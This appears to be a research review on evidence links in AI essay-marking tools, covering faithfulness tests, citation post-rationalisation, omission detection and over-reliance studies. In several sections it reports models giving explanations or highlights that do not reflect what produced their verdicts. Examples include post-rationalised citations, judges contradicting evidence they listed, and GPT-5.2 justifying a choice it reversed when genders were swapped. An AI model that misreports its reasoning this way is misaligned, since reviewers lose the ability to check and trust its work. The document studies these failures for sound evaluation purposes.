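Synchronised scrolling also moves one panel when the reviewer scrolls the other by hand. A good rule is to show the feedback box for the highlighted passage nearest the top of the screen. Matching the panels by proportion would work badly, since the middle of the essay rarely corresponds to the middle of the rubric. The software also has to ignore scrolling that it caused, or each panel will keep moving the other.

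### How much to highlight, and when

A highlight that is too short can leave out text the reviewer needs. If it covers only the word "substitutes", the reviewer has to look beyond it to see whether "in consumption" follows. Lou and colleagues found that AnchoredAI often picked very small pieces of text, and suggest that whole sentences or paragraphs might work better. One Michigan teaching assistant who disagreed with the AI read the highlighted part and also "around that". For most rubric items, it seems sensible to highlight at least a full sentence and keep the surrounding sentences in view.

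Highlighting can also cover so much that it no longer guides the reader. In the essays that Liu and colleagues studied, an instructor's comments together covered 43% of the text on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's covered 82% and GPT-5.2's 88%. If an interface showed all of GPT-5.2's highlights at once, the unmarked sentences would stand out more than the marked ones. An interface can address this by marking all linked text faintly and emphasising only the passages for the selected item.

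FeedbackWriter uses colour in the feedback panel to distinguish "met" from "missing". Using the same colours in the essay would cause problems where items overlap, because one sentence can satisfy one item and fall short on another. It would also reveal the AI's verdict before the reviewer reads the sentence. A single neutral colour in the essay avoids both problems. The panel should also state the verdict in words, for reviewers who can't distinguish the colours.

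Designers also have to decide whether evidence should always be visible or appear on request. SCILIRE displays a match signal for each value but shows the supporting text only when a researcher asks for it. The software then searches the paper for the three paragraphs whose wording best fits the value and shows the shared words in bold. This search is separate from the model's original extraction, so it finds text that could support the value, whether or not the model used it.

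In four trials, Bölücü and colleagues found that scientists looked at these tools or the original paper before most decisions to accept or reject a record. Some preferred the paragraphs and others went to the paper. These scientists were building datasets for their own research, so they had good reason to check. Showing evidence only on request may work less well for a tired teaching assistant, since people who asked a chatbot questions out of curiosity rarely opened its citations. For marking, it seems safer to show the linked sentence as soon as the reviewer selects an item.

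### Comments in the text compared with chat

Lou and colleagues also tested whether placing AI comments in the text changes how people use them. They asked 22 university students to revise sample essays for a US college admissions test using two interfaces, anchored comments and a chat window beside the document. With each interface, every student spent up to eight minutes on grammar, word choice and style in one essay, and up to eight minutes on the argument and structure of another.

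| Measure | Anchored comments | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, grammar and style task | 35.2 | 199.1 |
| Words per paste, argument and structure task | 68.9 | 185.8 |
| Share of the essay changed, grammar and style task | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" to the revision | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 80.7 | 51.8 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 73.0 | 41.4 |

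Students pasted in much larger blocks of text with chat than with anchored comments. One described copying in the whole revised essay after reading it over, but said that with anchored comments "it felt like I had to actually think about changes". Students also felt more in control with anchored comments. However, when they worked on argument and structure, the share of the essay they changed did not differ significantly between the two interfaces.

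The location of the comments may not explain all of this. Chat replies averaged 302 words, while anchored comments averaged 29 words and came about 14 or 15 at a time, so students had long passages to paste from chat but mostly not from the comments. A fairer test of location would show the same short comments in both places.

Lou and colleagues regard the extra effort as productive because students had to consider each change. They may be right, but they report no independent marks for the revised essays, and students rated their own performance about the same with both interfaces.

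The participants were also writers revising a text, not reviewers checking verdicts against a rubric, and the study did not measure whether they noticed wrong comments. The results suggest that anchored comments lead people to take suggestions one at a time, as a reviewer of rubric items needs to do. But a teaching assistant with 35 verdicts to review on each of many essays might respond to the extra mental demand by checking less.

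### Choosing the sentences is a judgment too

So far the problem has been finding the passage that the model's judgment refers to. People can also disagree about which passage the model should have chosen.

Liu and colleagues' study shows how large this disagreement can be. Two of 14 trained writing instructors and all four models commented on each essay. For each essay, everyone received the same three goals, drawn from a list covering the writer's position, claims, evidence, counterclaims and rebuttals. Instructors and models gave each kind of goal a similar share of their comments and placed those comments in similar parts of the essays, but they agreed much less about which exact sentences to comment on.

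Liu and colleagues compared pairs of comments on the same essay and goal, and counted how often the two shared at least one sentence:

| Goal | Two instructors | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 17% | 27% |
| Evidence | 21% | 27% |
| Counterclaim | 36% | 66% |
| Rebuttal | 31% | 60% |

Counterclaims and rebuttals probably produced more overlap because a school essay tends to contain few of them. An essay can make several claims, any of which might need work. The percentages also understate agreement somewhat, because one person could write several comments about the same goal, each on a different passage.

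Across all goals, comments by an instructor and a model overlapped in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 17.0% for comments by two instructors. Models and instructors often chose different sentences, but instructors differed from one another about as much. Models overlapped more with one another, which may reflect shared tendencies rather than better choices.

More than one placement can be reasonable for a comment. Two other instructors rated how well the comments on five of the essays were placed, without knowing who had written each comment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the instructors' comments averaged 4.19 and the models' 4.38. The sample was small and the two raters agreed only moderately across all their ratings, but they evidently found most comments from both groups well placed.

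A reviewer who would have highlighted a different sentence has therefore not necessarily found an error. The difference matters if the other sentence would change the verdict, as it would if the model had linked a mention of "substitutes" alone and missed "substitutes in consumption" two paragraphs later.

FeedbackWriter's task is narrower than the one Liu and colleagues set. Its model has to find where a student attempts a particular item, while theirs had to decide where advice would help most. People would probably agree more often on the narrower task. Lu and colleagues compared FeedbackWriter's verdicts with an expert's, but not its choice of sentences. The teaching assistants' corrections can't substitute for that comparison, because the assistants moved a highlight only 11 times in 703 essays.

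## Testing whether the linked sentences are the basis of the judgment

A marking model can give a verdict for one reason and highlight text that fits the verdict but played no part in it. For example, it might mark the almond-milk item "met" because the essay is fluent, then highlight a sentence about shoppers switching to oat milk. A reviewer would see the same screen if that sentence had been the real basis.

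In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite the documents. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce the answer from its training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In marking, it helps to judge support and influence separately, and to call a link faithful if the text influenced the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

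A reviewer deciding about one essay mainly needs to check the verdict, but whoever has to improve the system also needs to know what caused it. An instructor who rewrites a rubric item based on the highlights will fix the wrong thing if the highlighted sentences were not the basis for the verdicts.

### Finding the sentences before the verdict

FeedbackWriter's model lists the relevant sentences before it writes a rationale and a verdict. This order helps because the list can influence both, and because the model cannot choose sentences to suit a verdict it has already written. Links that a system adds after the answer cannot influence it, and Wallat and colleagues regard them as unfaithful by design.

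But listing the sentences before the verdict does not guarantee that the verdict is based on them. If the model still sees the whole essay when it gives the verdict, it can rely on sentences it did not list or on a general impression. It may also have chosen the sentences to support a verdict it was already likely to give.

A model can give a verdict that conflicts with the evidence it has just listed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined AI judges that checked claims against evidence and could return a verdict favouring neither side. In one condition, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list available. When judges took a side despite mixed evidence, they had usually listed the counterevidence themselves. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases. A marking model could similarly list a sentence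 in which the student contradicts the definition of substitutes, and then answer "met".

The verdict may also depend very little on the student's text. If it follows from the wording of the rubric item instead, no sentence in the essay is its basis. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found an association between the wording of rubric items and a judge's verdicts. To rule out differences in item difficulty, the study kept the conversation and the rubric item fixed and reversed the response, so that the verdict should reverse too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, changed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. Ambiguous items or badly constructed reversals may explain some of the failures, and a stronger model would probably do better.

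A designer can get a stronger guarantee by having one model select sentences and a second judge the essay from those sentences alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats such pipelines as faithful by construction, provided the two models are independent, because anyone can see which text the second model used.

This has a serious drawback for essays. If the first model misses the paragraph where the student explains the relationship between the two milks, the second cannot find it. Some items also depend on where a sentence appears. One Michigan item requires students to explain market failure before they discuss their chosen article, and a list of sentences could lose that order.

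### Deleting the linked sentences

If a designer wants the model to see the whole essay, the alternative is to test the links. ERASER, a benchmark for models that mark the text supporting their output, includes two tests of this kind. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original verdict on essay x. Let r be the linked sentences, and x∖r the essay without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

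sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

Comprehensiveness is how far support for the verdict falls when the linked sentences are removed. A large fall means that they mattered. Sufficiency is how far support falls when only the linked sentences remain. A low sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means that those sentences are enough to produce the verdict.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show why agreement with human highlights can't replace these tests. The researchers compared several ways of scoring which words a model had used to decide whether a movie review was positive. One method used the model's attention weights, internal numbers for how strongly it connects pieces of text. Another, LIME, repeatedly altered the review and recorded how the output changed. The attention scores matched the words people had marked better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect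 match). But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the words attention ranked highest and 0.058 for random words.

FeedbackWriter returns only "met" or "missing", with no probability attached. A tester can estimate one by running the same judgment many times and counting. Suppose that on each of two essays the model answers "met" in 19 of 20 runs. The tester then deletes the linked sentences and, as a comparison, the same number of sentences chosen at random:

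| Text given to the model | "Met" verdicts, first essay | "Met" verdicts, second essay |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Linked sentences deleted | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Random sentences deleted | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In the first essay, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, compared with a fall of 0.05 when random sentences are removed. This is no evidence that the link is faithful, because the 40 runs with and without the linked sentences produced only four "missing" verdicts, split one and three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 60% of the time.

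In the second essay, the model's verdict clearly depended on the linked sentences. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries, and deleting random sentences has almost no effect.

The tester should delete the linked sentences from both the essay and the model's list, so that the model can't read them, and then rerun only the verdict step. For comparison, the tester should do the same with several random sets of sentences of about the same length.

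Another difficulty is that FeedbackWriter runs GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.05, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. Twenty runs might all return "met" both before and after the deletion, even if the deletion nearly changed the verdict. The tester can raise the temperature, but would then be testing a slightly different system. Or the tester can keep the temperature, run each judgment once before and once after the deletion on several hundred essays, and count how often the verdict changes.

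In either case, this is a test to run in advance on a sample. With twenty runs in each of three conditions, it takes 60 calls per rubric item, or 2,100 for an essay with 35 items. FeedbackWriter needs only about a hundred calls to draft the feedback.

Deletion works poorly for "missing" verdicts. If the model answers "missing" and links the sentence that says only "substitutes", deleting that sentence leaves the essay even further short of the item, so the verdict will stay the same whether or not the model read the sentence. A better test is to repair the sentence by changing "substitutes" to "substitutes in consumption" and see whether the verdict becomes "met". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used the same logic when it reversed whole responses.

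### Repeated evidence and damaged text

A low comprehensiveness score does not prove that a link is unfaithful. The student may have explained the relationship twice in the first essay. If the model linked only one explanation, the other would still support "met" after the tester deleted the linked one. The tester can check by deleting both. If "met" then falls to 2 of 20, the model was relying on these explanations, and the link was incomplete rather than false.

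Sufficiency also helps. If the linked sentence alone yields "met" in 18 of 20 runs, the sufficiency score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the sentence can produce the verdict on its own. The score doesn't show whether the verdict was based on that sentence alone when the model had the whole essay.

The edited text can also mislead in the other direction. Deleting a sentence may leave the next one starting with "This is why", with nothing for "this" to refer to. The model may then answer "missing" because the argument no longer makes sense, not because the evidence is gone. Keeping only the linked sentences distorts the text more, since the model then has to mark an essay of one or two lines. Deleting random sentences as a comparison accounts for some of this damage, but a random sentence is often less important to the argument than a linked one. A smaller edit, such as replacing "are substitutes"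 with "are both popular" and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, does less damage.

### Tests of rationales and citations

The *ERASER* results come from models much older than those now used for marking, but recent work gives similar reasons for caution. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applied deletion tests to rubric-based assessment of teaching quality. It compared the sentences a language model gave as its reasons with sentences that had high Shapley values, which measure how much adding a sentence to different combinations of the others changes the score on average. The Shapley sentences were substantially more faithful, and the study concludes that current language-model rationales do not reliably show what produced a rubric score.

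The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because a method that works by adding and removing sentences should do well on a test that removes them. The method also needs many runs per essay. The finding about rationales is still a reason for caution with marking software, since asking the model which sentences it used is the way to build evidence links that takes the least computation.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added words instead of deleting them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they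 added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan take this as a sign that the model chooses citations by matching words. They also acknowledge that, once the words are in the passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check individual cases to see which explanation fits, so the figures may overstate the problem.

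Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The two results are not directly comparable because the earlier study used a different and much larger model and counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that the same words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted.

Khan and Bhuyan also show how a test without an unedited comparison can mislead. In one version, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model then cited that passage somewhere in its output in 79–90% of cases. That rate would look alarming without the comparison, but the model cited the passage in 100% of cases when no words were planted, because the test used only passages that it already cited. The same mistake is easy to make with essays, for example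 by reporting how often a judgment stays "met" after a deletion without checking how often it stays "met" when the unedited essay is rerun.

Rewarding right answers may not make links more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same base model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. They detected no improvement in how faithfully any of the agents cited, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. They gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the result may not hold in normal use. But a marking model trained only to match expert verdicts could plausibly have the same problem, because its training would not reward it for highlighting the sentences it used.

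### Auditing the whole chain of evidence

People can also audit links by reading them, as Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) did in *ProReviewer* for a system that reviews scientific papers. The system reads a paper section by section and logs the paper's claims along with its own open questions and notes. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite log entries, and the software rejects any point that does not. A reader can therefore trace a criticism to a log entry, and the entry to the paper.

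Two expert reviewers checked both steps for 30 papers, taking two strengths and two weaknesses from each:

| What they checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The cited log entries support the review point | 98.3% of 120 points |
| The log entry is faithful to the paper | 87.2% of 172 entries |
| The point has support, and all its entries are faithful | 84.2% of 120 points |

Most failures arose when information from the paper was recorded in the log. Some came from misreading tables. In one case, the log gave a setting's result as 0.5251, which was the number from another row, instead of 0.5336. Other failures were explanations that the log wrongly attributed to the paper. For example, one paper reported that compressing a model by 90% cut its computation by only 38%. The log added that the uncompressed attention layers accounted for most of the remaining computation, and the review repeated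 this as a weakness. Entries that answered the system's own questions were faithful less often (79.4%) than entries that recorded the paper's claims (88.9%).

Someone who compared the review only with the log would have found almost nothing wrong. The equivalent mistake in essay marking would be to check a comment against the model's rationale or paraphrase instead of the student's essay.

"Faithful" in this audit means that an entry describes the paper accurately. The audit does not show which entries influenced the review, because Fang and colleagues did not delete entries to see whether the review changed. There is some reason to think the log matters, because the system keeps only the log, the paper's table of contents and the latest passage it has read. But the review can leave out problems that the log records. In a separate test on papers to which other researchers had added logical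 errors, Fang and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that the reviews had missed. Where the missed error was a conclusion that no longer matched its results, the log had recorded the inconsistency in 44% of cases.

The audit is also small. One of two people labelled each paper, except for six that both labelled. They agreed on 95% of the labels for those six, although agreement is easier to reach when nearly everything passes.

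### Whether human markers rely on the passages they cite

Human markers may also cite passages that had little influence on their marks. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined 400 grading records in which ten tutors marked 100 narrative essays by secondary school students. The tutors gave a mark for each of ten criteria, such as plot and characters, and could highlight passages as evidence. Talsania and colleagues conclude that the criteria are central to the scores, while the highlighted passages matter little and may be justifications that tutors add afterwards.

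That may be true, but their measure could hardly have shown anything else. They reconstruct each tutor's score from the marks and passages on record. For a criterion with n highlighted passages, the reconstruction starts from

p = (1/n) × the sum, over the n passages, of (mark ÷ maximum mark).

The mark belongs to the criterion, so every passage linked to it contributes the same number. One tutor highlighted four passages about characters in an essay and gave 0.33 of the available marks. The formula gives (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33) ÷ 4 = 0.33. Deleting one passage gives (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33) ÷ 3 = 0.33. The result stays the same until the last passage is deleted, when p becomes zero by definition, whereas deleting a criterion removes its whole contribution immediately.

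A second check in the study has a similar flaw. Talsania and colleagues removed each criterion in turn and sorted some of them into two groups, those with a large effect on the reconstructed score and those with a small one. They then confirmed on the same records that removing the first group lowered the score by about 25% on average, and removing the second lowered it by less than 1%. Because they had sorted the criteria by this effect, they were bound to find a large difference.

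They also found only a weak relationship between the number of highlighted passages and the total score. We can infer little about influence from this, because a tutor can highlight four passages to show what is wrong with the characters, as the mark of 0.33 suggests. Talsania and colleagues caution that their analysis does not identify what caused the tutors' decisions.

A deletion test would come closer to answering the question. Tutors cannot forget a passage they have read, so researchers would need two comparable groups, one marking the original essay and the other marking the same essay without the linked passage.

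## Which judgments a linked passage can settle

A faithful link shows which sentences in the essay produced the AI's verdict. The reviewer still has to decide whether the verdict is right, and the linked passage helps much more with some verdicts than others.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves someone's decisions only so far as it lets her verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route to the exit, and a person accepts or rejects its answer. If the AI says only "yes", she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a route, she can check whether the route crosses a wall.

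They compare the route to a certificate in computer science. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an exponentially long search, but anyone can check a proposed colouring, the certificate, by looking at each connection once.

The explanation has to make checking much easier than doing the task. The maze experiments behind this example come from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which covers five studies with 731 people in total. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where the explanation saved more work, it reduced over-reliance.

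Highlighted text can settle some questions but not others. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted article, the highlight settles the question. But deciding whether a film review is positive can require reading the whole review. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer was "wowed" by the special effects at the start but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that answers "positive" can highlight the opening, which is real and relevant, and still mislead anyone who doesn't read on.

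### The evidence from earlier studies

Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification, and by whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Their table covers 29 tasks:

| Explanation allowed verification | Person and AI together beat both | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
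| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The 21 include predicting reoffending and spotting fake hotel reviews, mostly with explanations showing which features or words had influenced the AI. The five are mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI.

This striking pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgments about which explanations allowed verification, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, no explanation could fully verify a prediction about reoffending, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

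Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) dispute the theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, arguing that an explanation can help without revealing the answer, by prompting people to make better use of what they already know. A note that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case could do this. In marking, a warning that the AI often accepts plain "substitutes" wouldn't verify anything about the essay, but it would prompt a teaching assistant to look for the two missing words. Fok and Weld's "only" therefore seems too strong.

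Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two of the studies in the table. In the hotel study, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words, which can't help people verify anything, raised it by 7. Fok and Weld suggest that in studies like this, where the AI is much more accurate than people, explanations may simply persuade people to follow it. In the other study, on the sentiment of reviews, explanations made almost no difference.

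A written justification may not help either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether AI answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's justification.

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of how well justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They divide the answers into four groups, by whether the AI was right and whether a rater would have judged the answer correctly without the justification. The score is the rater's average accuracy across the groups:

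v = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4.

A rater who accepts everything scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, even if the AI is right 90% of the time. When other AI models were the raters, the more accurate models tested tended to score lower, mainly because raters found those models' wrong answers harder to catch. The tested models are no longer the strongest, but a better marking model could likewise make fewer errors and justify them more convincingly.

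### Points that are present and points that are absent

Most rubric items ask whether the essay contains something, which one passage can confirm but no passage can rule out.

Suppose the AI marks the almond-milk item "met" and links a sentence that calls the two milks "substitutes in consumption". Comparing that sentence with the item almost completes the reviewer's check. The remaining risk is that the student contradicts the point elsewhere, for example by calling the milks complements, which would rule out "met".

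Suppose the AI answers "met" but links a sentence that says only "substitutes". The reviewer can reject the link immediately, but she can't yet change the verdict to "missing", because the student may have written "in consumption" two paragraphs later.

When a point is correctly judged "missing", there may be no passage to link. Lu and colleagues describe a student who discussed only the oat milk market and never mentioned what happened to almond milk. No single sentence in that essay could show that the point was absent, so the reviewer has to search the whole essay or remember it well enough to confirm the judgment.

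This affects a large share of the work. Lu and colleagues' automated scoring gave first drafts 48% of the available marks on average, and final drafts 68%. The items carry different weights, but these averages suggest that about half the verdicts on a typical first draft, 17 or 18 of 35, are "missing". A reviewer can check many of these in one careful reading, which is a good reason to read the whole essay even when every item has a link.

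Software can sometimes settle whether a required item is missing. If the instructor insists on the phrase "substitutes in consumption" and a search finds no form of the word "consumption", the item is missing unless the student misspelled it. If the instructor accepts any wording, the same search result is much weaker evidence, because a student could express the idea by writing that shoppers now buy oat milk instead of almond milk.

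AI models also have trouble noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. The models they compared were much better at finding inserted lines. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to one another, handles gaps poorly because a gap contains nothing to attend to.

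AI judges still had trouble detecting omissions in a later study. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. Each judge scored a correct note and a copy with one error. Across eight designs, judges ranked the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so 50% is chance.

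Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped catch omissions, but rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones. A rubric already lists what to check, so FeedbackWriter avoids the hardest form of the question, "Is anything missing?"

Near misses remain difficult. The best of the eight designs ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time when the fact was gone, but 61% when a fragment of it survived, as "substitutes" does in the almond-milk essay. Fox and colleagues tested all eight with the model's extended reasoning off, so models might do better with it on.

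### Four kinds of rubric item

What an interface should show depends on what the item asks. The third example below is hypothetical, and the others come from the Michigan course:

| Kind of item | Example | What passages can settle | What the interface should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local statement | Almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption | "Met" | For "met", the sentence beside the item. For "missing", the nearest misses |
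| A point spread over the text | Consumers and producers both bear the burden of the tax | "Met", if the passages cover every part | A separate place for each part, with its passage or "none found" |
| An absence | The essay never confuses demand with quantity demanded | "Missing" | Any counterexample, and every use of the terms |
| Overall quality | The solution is thoughtful and well reasoned | Neither verdict alone | Passages for and against, with the whole text open |

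Nearest misses are the sentences that come closest to satisfying an item. They let the reviewer see whether the AI applied the standard too strictly. FeedbackWriter's model already lists failed attempts, which should provide most of what is needed to display them. The panel should make clear that the list may be incomplete, or reviewers could rely on it instead of searching the text themselves.

When a point is spread across a text, a reviewer who sees a single highlighted passage can miss a gap. One Michigan student explained how the tax affected consumers but ignored producers. A highlighted sentence about consumers would look relevant and correct, but an empty field labelled "producers" would show the reviewer what to search for.

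When an item requires that something be absent from the answer, the asymmetry reverses. If a student writes that the tax reduces demand for water, when it actually reduces the quantity demanded, that sentence alone settles "missing". To confirm "met", the reviewer has to check every place where the student could have made the mistake. Software can list each use of "demand", but it may miss the same confusion expressed in different words.

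Overall quality is harder to settle because people may disagree about the standard. Fok and Weld connect this to psychologists' distinction between problems with a demonstrably correct answer and matters of judgment. In experiments on problems with a correct answer, a group needed only one member who had it, provided the others could recognise it as right. A highlighted passage can't settle a judgment this way when markers disagree about what the item requires, as the Michigan assistants did. Showing passages on both sides at least guards against the mistake in the film review. If the instructor can say what "thoughtful" means, rewriting the item would be better.

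Reviewers can also vary how closely they check each verdict. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that rarely gives false positives, where a reviewer could accept the positive answers and scrutinise the negative ones. The Michigan assistants found FeedbackWriter's AI stricter than they were, which would be a reason to check "missing" verdicts most closely. However, the AI is too lenient on the almond-milk item, so the verdicts that get the closest check should differ from item to item.

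### Different kinds of support

Some statements that a passage supports can take a reviewer more work to confirm than others. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes replacing "supported" and "unsupported" with a set of support relations. If a source says "The cat sat on the mat", an AI can quote it, paraphrase it as "It sat on the mat", or deduce that the cat is able to sit. To conclude that an animal sat on the mat, the AI must also assume that a cat is an animal.

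In marking, the main relations could look like this:

| Relation | What the AI might write about an essay | What the reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The student calls the milks "substitutes" | That the words are there, which software can do |
| Paraphrase | The student explains that one milk can replace the other | That the meaning is the same |
| Deduction | The student recognises that producers bear part of the tax, because the essay says both sides do | That the conclusion follows |
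| Induction | The student understands substitutes, because several examples are correct | That there are enough examples and none to the contrary |
| Support that needs an assumption | The student means substitutes in consumption, because the sentence is about shoppers | That the instructor would accept the assumption |

The last row is the most useful for catching errors. The model may have quoted the right sentence exactly but supplied the words "in consumption" itself, which a simple "supported" label would hide.

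Sarkar and colleagues have proposed this taxonomy but not yet built or tested it. They acknowledge that annotators may struggle to apply the categories consistently, because almost any inference can be said to need an unstated assumption. They also leave open how to label support that conflicts or is spread over several passages. A teaching assistant with 35 items may have little use for five labels, but flagging verdicts that depend on an assumption could be worth trying.

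### Whether the link has to be faithful

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to verify the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and then justify it by careful reasoning. Others can use that justification to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how the person found it. The weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it works, but nobody could use them to verify a prediction.

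But a teaching assistant reviews many essays and learns what to expect from the AI. If the model bases its scores on fluency, its highlights on strong essays may still contain the required phrase, and she may conclude that the scores depend on that phrase. She would then be poorly prepared for a fluent essay that lacks it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's capabilities over time.

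Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this use of explanations. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected the models' explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations delivered:

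gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let a car continue straight because it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

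People may learn less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the same formula, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The questions and models differed from those in Mayne and colleagues' study, and both studies used written explanations rather than linked passages. Still, plausible highlights could easily make a teaching assistant too confident that she knows how the AI marks. She might learn more about where it fails from a record of the items her colleagues most often correct.

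## Experiments on catching errors and on trust

If Fok and Weld are right, a linked passage should help a reviewer reject a wrong AI judgment when the passage is enough to check that judgment, but help little otherwise. Several relevant experiments compare how people respond to a bare AI verdict, highlighted text, retrieved passages or a written explanation. None used FeedbackWriter, and only some involved teaching, so their results may not fully apply to essay marking.

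### Highlights and written reasons in a tutoring task

The experiment closest to marking comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a mathematics problem. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort rather than ability, so "good job" does not qualify. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the right answer for each message.

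Every participant made 20 judgments with each of five interfaces. One showed only the message. The other four added a verdict from GPT-4, alone, with a written reason, with highlighting in the message, or with both. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4's verdict was right on 16 of every 20.

| Interface | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, online | Seconds, tutors | Seconds, online | Over-reliance, tutors | Over-reliance, online |
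|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 | 7.2 | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 | 6.9 | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and reason | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 | 11.9 | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 12.6 | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 | 12.1 | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong items that people also got wrong. Participants in the first row saw no AI verdict to rely on but still got more than half of these items wrong, so the AI's mistakes were on messages that people also found hard. The AI's influence is the rise above that level, about 14 percentage points for tutors who saw only the verdict.

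Adding a written reason significantly increased over-reliance, but it also made people less likely to reject correct verdicts. Across both groups, people erred on about 17% of the items the AI got right when they saw the verdict alone, and on about 14% when they also saw the reason. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither addition significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed tutors down, from about six seconds with the verdict alone to ten or more with either addition.

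AI help overall raised accuracy slightly, but no group did as well as the AI. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 80%, while the best group averaged 76.8%. The online participants outscored the tutors because they deferred to the AI more. With highlighting, they were wrong on 9.9% of the items the AI got right, compared with 20.2% for tutors. Deferring works well when the AI is right 80% of the time, but it would have worked badly on the Munich quartile question, where the model was wrong almost half the time.

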